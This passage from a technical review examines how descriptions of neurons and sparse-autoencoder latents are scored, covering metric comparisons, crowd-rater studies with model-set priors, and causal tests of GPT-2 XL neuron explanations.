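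The large gap in faithfulness is less informative than it looks, because the interventions differed. For neurons, the researchers multiplied each neuron's existing activation, which changes little if the neuron is barely active. For SAE latents, they set the activation to multiples of the largest value they had observed.

Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge in these experiments and checked its ratings against those of the larger GPT-4o. The two models agreed on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as free of the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it and 45% of those it rated as partial cases. Agreement with a stronger model is useful evidence, but both models may make the same mistakes.

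FADE compares neurons and latents within one language model. It also scores neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but to compare description methods. If FADE were applied to two models with different architectures, it could show what kind of advantage one of them has. For example, a model that scores higher on clarity but lower on purity has features that are easier to trigger from a description but also respond more to other things.

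### Which metrics pick the right description

To find out whether a score favours the correct description, researchers need features whose meaning they already know. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics on such features. They start with a neuron that responds to pictures of pets. The description "animal" gets perfect recall, and "dog" gets perfect precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

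The tests described earlier, which randomly add or remove labels, generalise this example. Only five metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall didn't fall for any unit when extra labels made the concept too broad. FADE's clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of a metric that fell for only 53% of units when half the correct labels were removed, so they often fail to penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

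A second test used units with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. The researchers scored every unit against every concept and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. A perfect metric gets 1, and random scores get about 0.

| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | 0.88 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 |
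| F1 or intersection over union | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.66 |

Correlation ranks first when computed on a uniform sample, but last in this table when computed on a top-and-random sample. The simulation score therefore uses a good metric but loses much of its value because of how the passages are chosen. The averages combine language and vision results, and three of the four datasets contain images, so the exact figures may not hold for language models.

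Most of the failures happened because the concepts were rare. When a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could identify a description that was too broad. This also affects comparisons between architectures, which the study doesn't discuss. If a description fits all of a neuron's active passages and an equal number of inactive ones, as in the earlier example, its balanced accuracy is 0.9995 for a sparse neuron active in 0.1% of passages but only 0.875 for a dense neuron active in 20%. Detection with randomly chosen inactive passages would therefore give the sparse neuron's description a much higher score, even though half the passages each description fits are inactive.

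Oikarinen and colleagues included the outputs of linear probes among their units. A researcher could use probes to test the metric on two language models, by training them for the same concepts in both and checking how often the metric picks the correct description in each. If it succeeded much more often in one model, a gap in average scores between the two would be partly due to the metric.

### Ratings from a crowd

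Human studies usually show raters a neuron's strongest inputs and ask whether the description fits, which measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead used crowd workers to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the described concept over all inputs. The study later appeared at CVPR 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*. It covers two image models, but the problems it addresses also occur with text.

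Labelling all 50,000 test images for one description would cost about $600 with three raters per image, so the researchers showed raters only 90 images per description. They used SigLIP, a model that predicts how well a text fits an image, to choose mostly images that were likely to affect the correlation, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

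The workers also made mistakes on about 13% of images. Suppose a concept is present in 50 of the 50,000 images, and two raters label each one independently. Both would say yes to about 38 of the 50 correct images, and also to about 840 of the others. Two yes votes are therefore weak evidence for a rare concept, and the researchers combined them with a prior probability $\pi$ that the concept is present:

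$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{two yes votes}) = \frac{0.87^2\,\pi}{0.87^2\,\pi + 0.13^2\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With a prior of 1% for every image, the two votes give a probability of 31%. The researchers preferred to have SigLIP set the prior for each image. The same two votes then give 98% if SigLIP's prior is 50%, and 4% if it is 0.1%. An apparently human judgement can therefore depend heavily on a model's estimate.

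The study compared five ways of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from ResNet-50, a convolutional image model, and 100 from ViT-B-16, an image transformer. The table gives the average correlations, with standard errors between 0.006 and 0.022.

| Description method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ViT-B-16, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.238 |
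| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.166 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.152 |

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods, and Linear Explanations came first in every column. They also report that purely automated scoring with SigLIP ranked the methods much as people did, and conclude that this scoring is reliable. The agreement is closest when SigLIP also supplies the prior, which makes that agreement partly circular. With the flat prior, the automated and human rankings still match exactly on the transformer, but on ResNet-50 Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second.

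The same table also compares two architectures. With the flat prior, all five methods appear to describe ResNet-50's neurons better than the transformer's. With the SigLIP prior, three of the five appear to describe the transformer's neurons better. Most of these gaps are within sampling error, but the raters' answers are identical in both cases, so the way the researchers combined them is enough to change which architecture appears better described. Under the flat prior, the gap also varies by method, from 0.03 with Linear Explanations to 0.09 with Describe-and-Dissect.

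A similar study of two language models would involve the same choices, and concepts would usually be rare because the features are sparse. The five methods probably wouldn't rank in the same order. The researchers suspect that methods based on language models would do better on SAE latents, because a latent's strongest inputs describe it more fully.

### Confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons

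Bills and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unusual text, because the explanations described only a correlation. A few months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that the problem also occurred on ordinary text.

The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron's description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. If the description was right, the neuron should be active on all of these words and phrases. They also searched a large body of text for words that did activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description.

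On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them matched those descriptions. The combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

A description that is too broad can still get a simulation score of 0.8 or more, because OpenAI's top-and-random passages seldom include text that the description wrongly covers. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random test passages contains it and lowers the score.

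The test is stricter than simulation in one debatable way, because it counts any activation above zero as active. A description that misses many weak activations therefore loses as much recall as one that misses as many strong ones. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between F1 and the simulation score, but all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that it would hide most of any relationship.

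### Does the feature do what the description suggests?

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons carry the concept the model uses. They began with tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly. Given "The year after 2023 is", for example, the model should answer 2024. They would run the model on this sentence but replace a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They measured the share of these swaps that produced the expected change.

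They never found a task in which swapping a single neuron worked, so they swapped groups. They ranked the neurons in one or more layers by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to a concept such as numbers, verbs or locations, and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, these groups had no more effect than random groups of the same size. Neurons described in terms of numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons chosen because their activations matched the relevant words. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

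This last result shows that the neurons do matter to the model's computation and that GPT-4's explanations mostly failed to identify the important ones. The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-4's explanations, because the matching neurons were chosen using the test sentences. The explanations also described only what activates a neuron, and a neuron can respond to years without being where the model stores the year for this task. The experiment therefore shows that even a very high simulation score is poor evidence about what a neuron does, but it doesn't refute the score as a measure of what activates the neuron.

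Later work on SAEs supports the same conclusion. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tried replacing latents' real activations with ones predicted from the latents' descriptions while the model ran. If the descriptions captured the latents well, the model should have performed almost as before, but Paulo and Belrose describe the results as mostly negative. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared the interpretability of SAEs with their usefulness for steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening a feature. When they selected the features most effective for steering, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappeared, and in some cases became negative.

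Better descriptions can recover part of the missing information. Puri and colleagues tested descriptions based only on the words that a latent promotes in the output. Faithfulness rose from 0.21 with their usual descriptions to 0.29, but clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38. A stronger explainer that was still given only activating passages made little difference. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's descriptions both scored 0.17 on faithfulness, although GPT-4o's scored slightly higher on the other three measures.

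Huang and colleagues studied one model and caution against extending their results directly to new architectures, whose neurons may behave differently. Comparing two architectures with these swaps would require tasks that both models can do and groups of neurons of comparable size. In the sparse model from *Sparse Transformer*, only eight of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active on a token, so swapping 1% of them could replace everything the layer computes for that token. Swapping 1% in a dense model of equal width would leave most of the active neurons unchanged. It would be fairer to match the groups by their share of the layer's output than by number. If the sparse model's descriptions then identified influential neurons better than random choice did, and the dense model's did not, the sparse model's advantage would extend to what its neurons do.
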